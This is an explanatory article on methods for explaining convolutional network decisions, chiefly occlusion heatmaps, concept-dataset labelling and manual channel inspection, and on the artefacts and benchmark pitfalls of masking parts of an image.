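# Explaining the decisions of convolutional networks: occlusion heatmaps, annotated concept datasets and manual inspection of channels

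## Channels, class scores and three ways to explain a decision

A convolutional neural network is a program that turns an image into numbers through a series of layers, most of which apply small sets of learned weights at every position of their input. Early versions read handwritten digits. Convolutional networks came into general use for photographs in 2012, when one reached an error rate of 16.4% on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, compared with 26.1% for the runner-up (Zeiler and Fergus, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, 2013). Training adjusts the weights automatically until the network's labels agree with those that people gave the training images. Nobody decides what each weight is for, so a trained network doesn't come with an explanation of why it labels one photograph "car" and another "truck".

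Researchers have long had three ways to explain a network's decision. They can cover parts of the photograph and watch how the network's output changes. They can compare activity inside the network with images on which people have marked wheels, grass or stripes. Or they can look at whatever activates one part of the network most strongly and name it by eye.

### From pixels to a class score

Zeiler and Fergus trained an eight-layer network on 1.3 million ImageNet pictures. Its input is a square crop of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour planes, for example from a photograph of a car parked beside a strip of grass. The first layer holds 96 filters. A filter is a set of learned weights, in this layer a 7-by-7 grid for each colour plane, or 147 weights in all. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. The sum is large where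 the patch resembles the pattern in the weights, for instance at a dark-to-light edge along the car's roof. The filter then moves two pixels, a distance called its stride, and the network repeats the calculation.

A channel is the output of one filter across all positions, and its activation map is the grid of values it produces for one image. Hadji and Wildes (2018), in *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, stress that the same filter is used at every location, so these networks need far fewer weights than fully connected ones. Many papers call a channel a unit, a feature map or a neuron, and some use "filter" for both the weights and their output. *Feature Visualization* (2017) uses "neuron" only for a channel's value at a single position.

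A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces every negative value with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. Next, pooling shrinks each map. In this network, it keeps only the largest value in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood, again in steps of two. An edge that shifts by a pixel will often give the same pooled value, so the network becomes somewhat less sensitive to exact position. After both steps and a rescaling of values across channels, the image of the car is represented by 96 maps of 55 by 55 values.

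The second layer applies filters to these maps, as the first did to the pixels. Each filter spans all 96 channels, so it can respond to combinations, such as two edges meeting in a corner. Three more convolutional layers continue in the same way. By the end, the photograph has become 256 maps of 6 by 6 values, or 9,216 numbers in total. The network passes these to fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input and the grid arrangement disappears.

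The last layer yields one number per class. In the account that Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) give in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, this number stands for the amount of evidence for or against the class, and the network's decision is the class with the largest one. The raw number is the logit. A function called the softmax converts all the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

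p(car) = exp(z_car) / [exp(z_car) + exp(z_truck) + …]

where z is the logit of each class. "Class score" can mean either quantity, and the choice matters. Suppose a network knows only cars and trucks, and gives the photograph a logit of 4 for car and 2 for truck. The probability of "car" is then 0.88. If some change to the picture raises the truck logit to 4 and leaves the car logit where it was, the probability of "car" drops to 0.5, although the evidence for a car is exactly what it was before. *Feature Visualization* describes the same effect from the other side: when researchers search for an image that maximises a class probability, the easiest route is often to make the alternatives unlikely.

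### Why a deep channel's map is coarse

One value in an activation map depends on only part of the image. That part is its receptive field, and anything outside it has no influence on the value. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a formula for its width in a network with a single path from input to output:

r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) × (product of the strides of all layers before l)

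The sum runs over the layers l, and kₗ is the width of the window that layer l uses. After the first convolution and pooling in Zeiler and Fergus's network, the result is 1 + (7 − 1) × 1 + (3 − 1) × 2 = 11. Each of the 55-by-55 values therefore depends on a patch 11 pixels wide, which is enough to cover part of the car's door handle but not the door. Because the strides multiply, the field widens quickly with depth. Araujo and colleagues calculate a field 212 pixels wide for the final map of VGG-16, which takes images 224 pixels wide. For the deeper ResNet-50, they calculate 483 pixels, which is wider than the whole image.

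The same strides that widen the receptive field also make the map coarser. In VGG-16's final map, neighbouring values correspond to points 32 pixels apart in the photograph. A 6-by-6 map laid over a 224-pixel image has one value for about every 37 pixels along each side, so a wheel of that size might fall on a single cell. Comparing such a map with the photograph requires enlarging it. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) use bilinear interpolation, placing each value at the centre of its receptive field and filling in the pixels between with weighted averages of the nearest values. The averaging makes the enlarged map look smooth but adds no detail to the original 36 values.

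Placing a value at the centre of its receptive field needs some justification when that field covers most of the car and much of the street. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) provide part of it in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They found that a pixel's influence falls off from the centre roughly as a bell curve, so only a fraction of the theoretical receptive field has real weight. Pixels near the centre have more influence because more paths through the layers connect them to the value. A bright spot over the wheel is therefore a fair sign that something at or around the wheel excited the channel, but it doesn't rule out an influence from further away.

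### One decision, or the whole network

Samek and colleagues distinguish local analysis, which explains a single decision, such as why a network called a particular photograph a car, from global analysis, which examines what the network has learned to detect. One global method searches for the image that gives the highest possible score for "car". Such a prototype may show that the network has learned what cars generally look like. Samek and colleagues point out that it is of little use for a particular photograph near the boundary between car and truck, where one wants to know which features counted for the decision and which against.

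Local analysis also has a gap, which Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) illustrate in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* with a network that estimates people's ages from their faces. The network put three people in the age groups 3–7, 25–32 and over 60, but all three heatmaps highlighted the area around the eyes, so they did not help to tell the cases apart. The researchers found large irises behind the first decision and heavy wrinkles behind the last only after they looked at the channels involved and at other images that mattered to those channels. They say that a local method shows where the important information is and a global method shows what the network can recognise, but each leaves the user to guess the rest.

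### What each method is for

Occlusion shows which region of an image the class score depends on. The user slides a grey square across the photograph of the car, runs the network again for each position, and records the score. If the score for "car" falls sharply when the square hides the front wheel, the score depended on that part of the picture. The procedure needs only the input and the output, so Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, class it among the methods that treat the network as a black box. The result is local, meaning that it applies only to this car in this photograph, and it does not show whether the roundness of the wheel, its spokes or the dark tyre made the difference.

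Researchers use a concept dataset to find out which known concept, if any, a channel matches. A concept here is a property of images that people can name, and the dataset consists of images on which annotators have marked, often pixel by pixel, where each concept appears. Bau and colleagues run the whole dataset through the network and measure how well the areas where a channel responds strongly overlap with the areas marked "wheel", "grass", "red" and so on. This produces a label for the channel, which describes the network and can be found without using the image of the parked car.

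In manual inspection, a person looks at the images that activate a channel most, or at synthetic images made to activate it, and describes what they have in common. The person isn't limited to a fixed list of concepts. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a channel in the network InceptionV1 that responds to wheels at the bottom of its window and car windows at the top. They call it a car detector. A concept dataset could supply "wheel" or "car" as a label, but a person can also notice that the car windows are above the wheels. Bau and colleagues were wary of relying on a viewer to interpret visualizations, and wanted a procedure that would attach the labels directly.

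Explanations of a channel and of a class score can differ for the same photograph and both be correct. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a test picture of a car and recorded the probability of the correct class and the activity of the channel that had responded most strongly in the last convolutional layer. That channel responded to text on the car, but the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. In another picture, the strongest channel responded to people's faces while the probability depended on a dog. Zeiler and Fergus attribute the difference to the classifier's use of many channels at once. Someone who labelled the strongest channel "text" or "faces" would therefore have described the channel correctly without explaining the decision.

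### How Oramas and colleagues framed the choice

In *Visual Explanation by Interpretation* (2017, later presented at the ICLR 2019 machine-learning conference), Oramas, Wang and Tuytelaars compare these methods and list their drawbacks. They use "interpretation" to mean understanding what a trained model has learned and "explanation" to mean justifying a single decision. They write that interpretation is usually done by manual inspection of every filter (or a random sample of them) or by exhaustive comparison with an annotated dataset.

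They object that manual inspection is tiring and introduces the inspector's subjective bias. A deep network has thousands of channels, and a person who works through all of them will not judge the last as carefully as the first, so the results become noisy. Annotated datasets avoid the tedium but can only reveal concepts that somebody has annotated. Bau and colleagues concede that a channel will score badly if it matches an understandable concept missing from their dataset. Adding concepts takes a lot of work, since someone has to outline each new one by hand in many images.

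Oramas and colleagues also criticize the images that both routes rely on. Enlarged activation maps lose detail in deep layers, and they cannot be made for fully connected layers, which have no grid to enlarge. The main alternative, tracing a channel's activity backwards through the layers to the pixels, gives finer images, but strides larger than one leave a grid-like pattern in them.

The resolution of an occlusion heatmap depends on the size of the covered region. With a square as large as the car's wheel, the heatmap cannot distinguish the hub from the tyre. Oramas and colleagues discuss occlusion under interpretation, as a way to visualize properties of the function that the network computes, but also note that people use it at test time to find the regions that matter for classifying an image. By their own definitions, that second use is much closer to explanation, so the two categories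 appear less distinct than their names suggest.

"Visual Explanation by Interpretation" proposes using the class labels of the training images, with no further annotation, to select a small set of relevant channels, and showing heatmaps for those channels beside each prediction. It also introduces an8Flower, a synthetic dataset in which the feature that separates the classes is known in advance.

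### Two meanings of "ablation"

Work on explaining networks uses "ablation" for two operations that are easy to confuse. One removes part of the image, and "occlusion" is the clearer name for it. Covering the car's wheel with a grey square changes the network's input but not the network itself, so the activation of every channel whose receptive field overlaps the square may change, whether the channel responds to wheels, edges or the colour grey.

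The other operation, channel ablation, removes part of the network. The experimenter sets a channel's activation map to zero, or to some other constant, and leaves the photograph unchanged. If the channel responds to wheels, its response disappears at both wheels of the parked car and at those of any other vehicle in the street, while the other channels in that layer keep their values. Oramas and colleagues ran both kinds of experiment. To test their selected channels, they set them to zero and measured how far classification accuracy fell. They also tested the image regions that their heatmaps had marked as relevant, by covering them and measuring the change in the network's confidence. Zeiler and Fergus use the term more broadly, and their "ablation study" measures how much different layers of the model contribute to its performance.

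## How an occlusion heatmap is made and read

To make an occlusion heatmap of the parked car, the user first chooses the size of the patch that will cover part of the photograph, its stride and the fill, such as a uniform grey. A program then works through these steps:

1. Run the network on the whole photograph and record the score for "car".
2. Copy the photograph and replace the pixels under the patch with the fill.
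3. Run the network on the copy and record the score for "car" again.
4. Subtract the second score from the first, and store the difference for that position.
5. Move the patch by one stride and repeat, until it has visited the whole photograph.

As a formula, the value for patch position p is

R_p = f(x) − f(x with p covered)

where x is the photograph and f is the class score. A positive value means that covering the region lowered the score, so the region counted in favour of "car". A negative value means that the score rose. When Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, mapped the evidence for "cockatoo" in a picture of one, the bird's face supported the label but parts of its body counted against it, probably because the network took them as signs of a white wolf, its second choice.

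If the stride is smaller than the patch, neighbouring positions overlap and most pixels receive several values. Zintgraf and colleagues give each pixel the average of the values from all the patches that covered it. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) does the same with a 5-by-5-pixel window that moves one pixel at a time.

Suppose the photograph consists of nine blocks in three rows, and the patch covers two by two blocks and moves by one block. It then has four positions. The network gives the whole photograph a logit of 8 for "car". The logit is 7 with the top left covered, 9 with the top right covered, 3 with the bottom left covered (where the front wheel is) and 6 with the bottom right covered. The differences are 1, −1, 5 and 2, and averaging them gives this map:

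| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Middle | 3 | 1.75 | 0.5 |
| Bottom | 5 | 3.5 | 2 |

Only one patch position covers the bottom-left block, so its value stays at 5, while all four cover the centre block. The zero in the top row is the average of 1 and −1, so it doesn't show that the block had no effect.

The meaning of the colours varies between papers. Zintgraf and colleagues use red for evidence for a class and blue for evidence against it. The occlusion maps in *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) do the opposite, with blue marking regions that lower the score when covered.

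### The number of runs

For an image W pixels wide, a patch P pixels wide and a stride of s pixels, the patch has (W − P)/s + 1 positions along each side. A 32-pixel patch with an 8-pixel stride on a 224-pixel image has (224 − 32)/8 + 1 = 25 positions along each side, so the network runs 25 × 25 = 625 times, plus once for the uncovered image. With a stride of one pixel, the 625 runs become 37,249.

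*Occlusion sensitivity*, a documentation page for the Xplique software library for explaining networks, gives an example with a 10-pixel patch and a 2-pixel stride. A 224-pixel image would then require 11,664 runs of the network. According to the page, small values can make the computation very long, and large ones may not be accurate enough. The runs are independent, so a program can process them in batches.

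Zintgraf and colleagues needed 20 minutes per image for AlexNet, 30 for GoogLeNet and 70 for VGG, three widely used networks of the time. They tried ten fills at each position, which multiplied the work by ten. Hardware is faster now, but images in some fields are much larger than 224 pixels. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for analysing tissue slides, still considers occlusion feasible only for selected tiles from each slide.

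### Object or context?

A network could label the parked car correctly because it recognises either the car or the street. Zeiler and Fergus used their grey square to find out which. For each of three test pictures, they drew one map showing the probability of the correct class at every position of the square, and another showing the most probable label.

One picture showed a Pomeranian, a small long-haired dog, with a ball. For most positions of the square, the label remained "Pomeranian". When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of that class dropped sharply, and if the ball was still visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball". The first map shows only that covering the face removed evidence for the dog, while the second shows which class replaced it, in this case one for which the picture already contained evidence.

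Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network was locating the objects in the scene and not just using their surroundings. That holds for their three examples, but results differ for other pictures and networks. Zintgraf and colleagues found that, for a picture of a balloon, AlexNet seemed to rely more on the sky than GoogLeNet and VGG did, while VGG gave by far the most weight to the balloon's basket. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, describe a picture that GoogLeNet labelled "chocolate sauce", in which hiding a spoon lowered the score more than hiding the jar. They suggest that spoons are more common than jars in the training pictures of that class. An occlusion heatmap can therefore reveal a reliance on context, but a separate one has to be made for each picture.

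### How patch size changes the map

Selvaraju and colleagues made occlusion maps for the class "tiger cat" from one picture of a cat and a dog, using square patches 10, 15, 25, 35, 45 and 90 pixels wide. They judged 35 pixels a good compromise between sharp results and a smooth appearance. Zintgraf and colleagues chose 10 pixels for the same reason. The two groups filled the patches differently and judged the results by eye, so neither number is a standard.

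A small patch on the car's wheel leaves most of the wheel visible, and the network may recognise it as easily as before. The drops are then small and irregular. Zintgraf and colleagues found that removing a single pixel had a measurable effect, which they had not expected, but they found it hard to make sense of which pixels counted for the class and which against. A 90-pixel patch covers the wheel, the door above it and some of the road at once, and the map assigns the resulting drop to all of them. In an example from *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017), the map concentrated on the main subject of the photograph only when the grey patches were large.

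The map for a large patch is not just a blurred version of the map for a small one, because the network doesn't simply add up the contributions of the pixels. Zintgraf and colleagues note that their maps for different window sizes are not averages of one another. A region that appears at several patch sizes is thus better supported than one that appears at a single size.

### Logits and probabilities can give different maps

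The network from the previous section, which distinguishes only cars from trucks, gave logits of 4 for "car" and 2 for "truck", and a probability of 0.88 for "car". Because both vehicles have wheels, covering the front wheel might lower both logits by 2. A heatmap based on the "car" logit would then show a drop of 2 at the wheel, while one based on the probability would show no change there, because the difference between the logits stays the same.

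Zintgraf and colleagues found this effect in AlexNet with a picture of an elephant, for which the three highest-scoring classes were all kinds of elephant. The maps based on logits were similar, since the same features are evidence for each kind. The maps based on probabilities differed, and showed that the network used the ears to choose between the three. Logits are therefore better for finding out what the network treats as evidence of an elephant, and probabilities for finding out why it chose one kind over another.

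Probabilities also change very little when the network is very confident. With logits of 10 for "car" and 2 for the only other class, the probability of "car" is 0.9997. If covering part of the image lowers the "car" logit to 8, the probability is still 0.9975, so the map would be almost blank. Zintgraf and colleagues compare odds, p/(1 − p), on a logarithmic scale, which makes such changes visible while still taking the other classes into account. Xplique's formula uses the logit, whereas Zeiler and Fergus mapped the probability.

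### When two regions work together

Selvaraju and colleagues call occlusion an obvious choice of reference for testing whether other heatmaps are faithful to the network. Each value in an occlusion heatmap is the measured change in the score when one region is covered and everything else stays visible, so it can mislead when the network combines evidence from several regions.

Suppose the logit for "car" is 10 when the photograph shows both wheels and 2 when it shows neither. If one wheel is enough for the full score, covering either wheel alone changes nothing, so the heatmap is blank at both, although covering them together would lower the logit by 8. If the full score requires both wheels, covering either one lowers the logit by 8, and the two values add up to 16, twice the wheels' combined effect.

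Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, give an example in which a network scores a scene as a study room:

f = 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book

Each object counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. The book adds 3 to the score by itself, and the book, desk and lamp add another 2 if all three are present, for a total of 5. Covering the book removes both terms and lowers the score by 5. Covering either the desk or the lamp lowers it by 2. The occlusion values add up to 9 because the same 2 points are counted once for each of the three objects.

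Evidence of this kind also occurs in real networks. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports images in which one small patch was enough for the network to recognise the object, yet removing that patch did not lower its confidence. In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) looked for such cases systematically by dividing each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images into 49 patches. They searched for the smallest sets of patches that kept at least 90% of a VGG network's original confidence when the rest of the image was blacked out or heavily blurred. For about 80% of the images, ten patches or fewer were enough, roughly a fifth of the area. In a picture of a goldfinch, several different regions were each sufficient.

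It is less clear how common such alternatives are. Shitole and colleagues write that images have about two sufficient regions on average when the regions aren't allowed to overlap. But their breakdown by image lists only one for 79% to 87% of the images, depending on the search method, and two for 9% to 15%, which doesn't fit the averages they give. The breakdown does support the weaker claim that a noticeable minority of images contain separate regions that would each be enough for the decision. An ordinary occlusion heatmap may miss both regions in such images.

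### Random masks

One remedy is to cover many regions at once in different combinations. In the method of Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, a program makes a grid of 7 by 7 cells and switches each cell on or off at random, with equal chances. It enlarges the grid to the size of the image with soft edges, shifts it by a random amount and multiplies the image by it, which darkens the cells that are off. Then it runs the network and repeats the whole procedure with a new mask. The value of a pixel is

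S(pixel) ≈ Σ f(image × Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(pixel) / (N × average value of M)

where Mᵢ is one of N masks. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) puts this more simply: leaving aside the soft edges, it is the average score over the masks in which the pixel is visible.

In the example where either wheel is enough, the score is 10 whenever the front wheel is visible. The average for an irrelevant patch of grass is 8, because at least one wheel is visible in three-quarters of the masks. Both wheels now stand out from the background, which they did not with single-patch occlusion. The background is no longer zero, so only differences within the map are informative.

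Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 random masks per image for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. They compared the results with a sliding window of 64 pixels and a stride of 8, which takes 441 runs. Their deletion test removes pixels in order of importance in the map and tracks the probability of the class. A lower average is better, and ResNet-50 averaged 0.108 with random masks and 0.142 with the sliding window. Their insertion test adds the pixels back to a blurred image, so a higher average is better, and the results were 0.727 with random masks and 0.662 with the sliding window. Random masks scored better on both tests but used about 18 times as many runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from combining regions. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge the heavy computation and say that the maps are sometimes noisy, especially for objects of varying sizes.

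### Optimised masks

Fong and Vedaldi search for a single good mask instead of averaging over thousands. In what they call the deletion game, the aim is to hide as little of the image as possible while lowering the class score as far as possible:

minimise λ × (hidden area) + f(image with that area hidden)

The number λ sets the penalty for hiding more of the image. The program starts with a circular mask in the middle of the image and improves it over 300 steps. At each step, it uses the network's weights to calculate how a small change in each part of the mask would alter the score. This takes fewer steps than the sliding patch's 625 runs, but each step also requires a backward pass through the network, and the method works only if the network's weights are accessible.

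An unconstrained search can also find masks that disrupt the network's prediction without hiding the object. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask added swirls along the rim of a cup. To avoid such masks, Fong and Vedaldi use a coarse, smooth mask, shift it slightly at random during the search, and hide regions by blurring them.

Their reverse version, the preservation game, looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high. If either wheel is enough for the classification, the deletion game has to hide both, while the preservation game can keep just one. If the network needs both wheels, the deletion game can hide just one, but the preservation game has to keep both. Comparing the two results can distinguish cases that look the same in a single map. Sagemüller and Verdier (2022), in *Ablation Path Saliency*, tested gradual versions of the two games and found that the features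 whose removal destroys a classification are often not the ones that best preserve it. In many of their examples, any one of several features was enough to keep the class.

The optimised masks beat plain occlusion in some tests but not others. When Fong and Vedaldi used both methods to draw boxes around objects in ImageNet pictures, the masks had error rates of 43% to 44% and occlusion had error rates of 49% to 51%. They also checked whether the strongest point of each map lay on the right object in a harder set of photographs, and it did in 44.5% of cases for occlusion and 37.5% for the masks. They had not expected the masks to do especially well on this test, since the smallest decisive region need not be on the object.

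### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Imagine starting with a fully covered photograph and uncovering its regions one at a time in random order. Each region receives the change in the score at the moment when it appears, and its Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S and i visible) − f(only S visible)]

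The sum runs over every set S of the other regions, where n is the number of regions and |S| is the size of S. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes occlusion as a Shapley estimate from just one of these sets, where every other region is visible.

In the study-room example, the book receives 3 plus a third of the shared 2, or about 3.67, and the desk and the lamp receive about 0.67 each. The values add up to 5, as they should. An image cut into 49 patches has 2⁴⁹ possible sets of patches, more than 560 trillion, which is too many to run. Samek and colleagues describe Kernel SHAP, an approximation that samples some of the sets and fits a linear model to the resulting scores.

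The methods give the following results for the two wheels. The random-mask values are averages over all combinations, listed with the wheel first and the irrelevant background second.

| Method | Either wheel is enough | Both wheels are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, each wheel | 0 | 8 |
| Random masks, wheel and background | 10 and 8 | 6 and 4 |
| Shapley value, each wheel | 4 | 4 |
| Least to hide to lose the score | both wheels | one wheel |
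| Least to keep to hold the score | one wheel | both wheels |

Shapley values divide the credit correctly but are the same in both columns. With random masks, the wheels stand out by 2 in both columns. Neither map shows whether the network could do without one wheel.

Ancona and colleagues proved a related limit for five methods, including covering one feature at a time. With any of these methods, the values of the features in every group can add up to the effect of removing that group only if the network behaves like a linear function, because one number per feature cannot record how features interact. In an experiment with a handwritten zero, they removed pixels in the order given by single-pixel occlusion. The score at first changed faster than with a competing method based on gradients, but after about 20 pixels the competing method had identified the more important ones. They conclude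 that single-feature occlusion is better at identifying the few most important features, and that other methods are preferable for effects that depend on many features together.

### Where, but not what

All of these maps assign values to places in an image, so they don't show which property of a place affected the network. Petsiuk and colleagues ran their method on a picture of several sheep that a ResNet-50 had partly labelled "cow", and the map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep. They suggest that the network had seen few black sheep in training. This is plausible, but the map would look the same if the animal's posture or the outline of its head had caused the mistake. Testing the explanation would require changing the sheep's colour without changing its shape.

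Selvaraju and colleagues make a similar point about their own heatmaps, which easily locate a cat but don't show why the network calls it a "tiger cat". They combine the heatmaps with a second, finer method that highlights the stripes, the pointed ears and the eyes. A smaller occlusion patch could narrow the location to a single stripe, but it couldn't show whether the network responds to the stripe's colour, edges or direction.

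## Artefacts caused by covering part of an image

An occlusion heatmap is made by comparing a photograph with partly covered copies of it. *Explaining by Removing* connects this reasoning with Mill's method of difference, which looks for a cause by comparing two cases that differ in only one respect. Covering a car's front wheel with a grey square doesn't quite meet that condition, because it removes the wheel but also adds a flat colour and four straight edges. If the score for "car" falls, the missing wheel may be the reason, or the network may be responding to the square itself.

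The covered photograph is also out of distribution, meaning that it is unlike the images used to train the network. Few training photographs contain grey squares, so training did not teach the network to treat one as missing information. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call the resulting distortion missingness bias.

### A black patch that looks like another bird

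Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, covered the main object in ImageNet photographs with patches that followed its outline exactly. When they covered a prairie grouse in black, the network often labelled the picture "black grouse", a different bird.

Suppose a network has only two classes, "prairie grouse" and "black grouse", and gives the uncovered photograph logits of 6 and 3 respectively. The probability of "prairie grouse" is then 0.95. Covering a wing with a black patch lowers the "prairie grouse" logit to 5. If the patch had no other effect, the probability would fall to 0.88. But the patch resembles black plumage and raises the "black grouse" logit to 6, so the probability falls to 0.27. The heatmap shows a drop of 0.68, of which only 0.07 comes from the missing wing. A map based on the "prairie grouse" logit would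 avoid this error, unless black plumage also lowers that logit.

A patch can also keep a score high if its outline resembles the object it covers. A black patch shaped like a pair of sunglasses still looks like sunglasses, as a grey one shaped like an obelisk still looks like an obelisk. To test the effect of the outline, Balasubramanian and Feizi cut each mask into four quarters and moved them to the opposite corners of the image. For sunglasses and obelisks, this made much less difference with black or grey patches than with their own method, which hides the patch itself from the network. They conclude that the network was using the outline. In such cases, a heatmap would understate how much the object matters, rather than overstate it as with the grouse.

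### What "removing" a region means

Plain occlusion replaces the covered region with a constant. If x_S is the visible part of the image, r is the fill and f is the class score, the score after removal is

F(x_S) = f(x_S, r)

The alternative is to treat the region as unknown and average the score over everything that it might have contained:

F(x_S) = Σ f(x_S, x_R) × p(x_R | x_S)

The sum runs over the possible contents x_R, and p(x_R | x_S) is the probability of each, given the visible part. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) lists both versions and a third that draws the contents from p(x_R), independently of the rest of the image.

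The choice can change the result greatly. In the example from the previous section, the logit for "car" was 8 for the whole photograph and 3 with the front wheel covered, a difference of 5. Suppose that nine out of ten plausible contents for that region include a wheel and give a logit of 8, while the tenth has no wheel and gives 3. The average is then 7.5, and the difference is only 0.5, because the rest of the car already makes a wheel very likely.

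*Explaining by Removing* argues that averaging over contents that fit the rest of the image is the only approach consistent with the standard axioms of probability. This approach measures how much the region contributes beyond the rest of the image. Someone who wants to know whether the network responds to wheels could therefore misread the 0.5 as showing that it doesn't. The true probabilities are unknown for photographs, so any program that uses this approach has to approximate them with a second model.

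### Mazes and crossword puzzles

Jain and colleagues divided 10,000 ImageNet photographs into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and removed more and more of them. For a ResNet-50, they painted the removed patches black. They compared the ResNet with a vision transformer, which converts each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Because a transformer accepts any number of tokens, they could leave out the tokens for the removed patches instead of filling them in.

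When half of the patches were removed at random, the ResNet-50 assigned many photographs to a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while the transformer's labels remained evenly spread. The ResNet-50 also changed its label quickly when the least relevant patches were removed first, although those patches should have contained little evidence. Once a quarter of the image was black, its new labels had little connection in meaning to the old ones. Filling the patches with the average colour, a random colour or random pixels instead of black had similar effects.

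This comparison changes both the architecture and the way of removing patches, so Jain and colleagues also tested the transformer with black patches. It performed considerably better than the ResNet-50, though not as well as when they dropped the tokens. Part of its advantage therefore does not come from avoiding a fill.

Balasubramanian and Feizi found another sign that the pattern of patches matters. The table gives the average accuracy of a ResNet-50 as they removed patches of the same size, from none of the image to all of it:

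| Fill | Random order | Most relevant first | Least relevant first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Grey | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Layer masking (their method) | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

When removed patches were filled with black or grey, removing patches at random did more damage than removing the most relevant ones first. Loss of content alone cannot explain this. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that scattered black squares look like a crossword, whereas the most relevant patches tend to form one connected area. With their method, removing the most relevant patches first did more damage than random removal.

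These experiments hide much more of the picture than an ordinary occlusion patch does. A patch 32 pixels wide covers only 2% of a 224-pixel image. The results therefore apply most directly to methods that hide many regions at once, such as random masks and approximations of Shapley values. Jain and colleagues studied one such method, LIME, which hides random sets of regions and fits a linear model to the scores. They ran it on the ResNet-50 with eight fill colours and compared the most important regions for all 28 pairs of colours. The explanations agreed hardly more than random explanations did.

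### Retraining the network

Missingness bias also affects the deletion test from the previous section, a common way to judge heatmaps also known as pixel flipping. When Jain and colleagues applied the test to the ResNet-50, deleting parts of the image at random changed the label about as fast as deleting the parts LIME ranked as most important to that network.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They make a heatmap for every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. The training and test images then contain the same kind of fill, so if the new network's accuracy is low, the removed pixels contained information needed for classification.

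Retraining a network on partly covered images recovers most of the accuracy lost by covering them. A ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 76.68% on complete ImageNet photographs. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels, the original network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, but new networks trained on such images reached 63.53%. The altered images still contained most of the information needed for the task, but the original network could not use it in that form.

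They also tested the procedure on artificial data with 16 input values, only four of which were informative. They deliberately used the worst possible ranking, which removed the uninformative values first. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell, as it would with a good ranking. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until three-quarters of the values had been removed and only the informative ones were left.

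The main objection is that retraining produces a different network from the one being explained. The network that reached 63.53% had learned to work from scattered pixels, and it may use evidence that the original did not. Hooker and colleagues concede that the two networks differ, but argue that a fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the removed pixels were informative to the original. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been irrelevant, or other pixels may contain the same information. ROAR also requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 kinds of heatmap on three image collections, and trained five networks for each level of removal.

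In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, latest version 2026), Song, Cha and Seo found that ROAR also rewards blurry heatmaps. They removed half of each image in a collection of bird photographs in two ways, neither of which used information about the network. After retraining, accuracy was 71% when they removed random pixels and 28% when they removed a single random rectangle. They then smoothed existing heatmaps with a standard blur, which cannot add information about the network. This improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the score on ROAD, a later variant designed to correct other weaknesses of ROAR, in 78 of 81.

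A good ROAR score is thus weak evidence that a heatmap is faithful. Occlusion heatmaps may have an unfair advantage in the test because averaging overlapping patches makes them smooth, but Song and colleagues did not include them.

### How the fill changes the ranking of methods

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured how much the fill affects pixel flipping without retraining. They combined five fills, four ways of dividing the image (into 25 to 5,000 segments) and two versions of ResNet-50. With each of the 40 set-ups, they ranked the same explanation methods on 100 ImageNet photographs.

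The 40 set-ups produced 17 different rankings when the most influential segments were removed first, and 23 when the least influential were removed first. With pieces of training images as the fill, integrated gradients, which adds up the network's sensitivity to each pixel along a path from a blank image to the photograph, came first of three methods in one removal order and last in the other. With fills from a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, the two results were reversed. Someone promoting a method could therefore choose a set-up in which it ranks first.

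To find out which fills are reliable, Blücher and colleagues score how far the covered images leave the model's scope, meaning the range of inputs on which its output can be trusted. They remove segments in random order and record the probability of the original class after each step:

R-OMS = average over random orders of (1/n) × Σ f(image with s segments removed)

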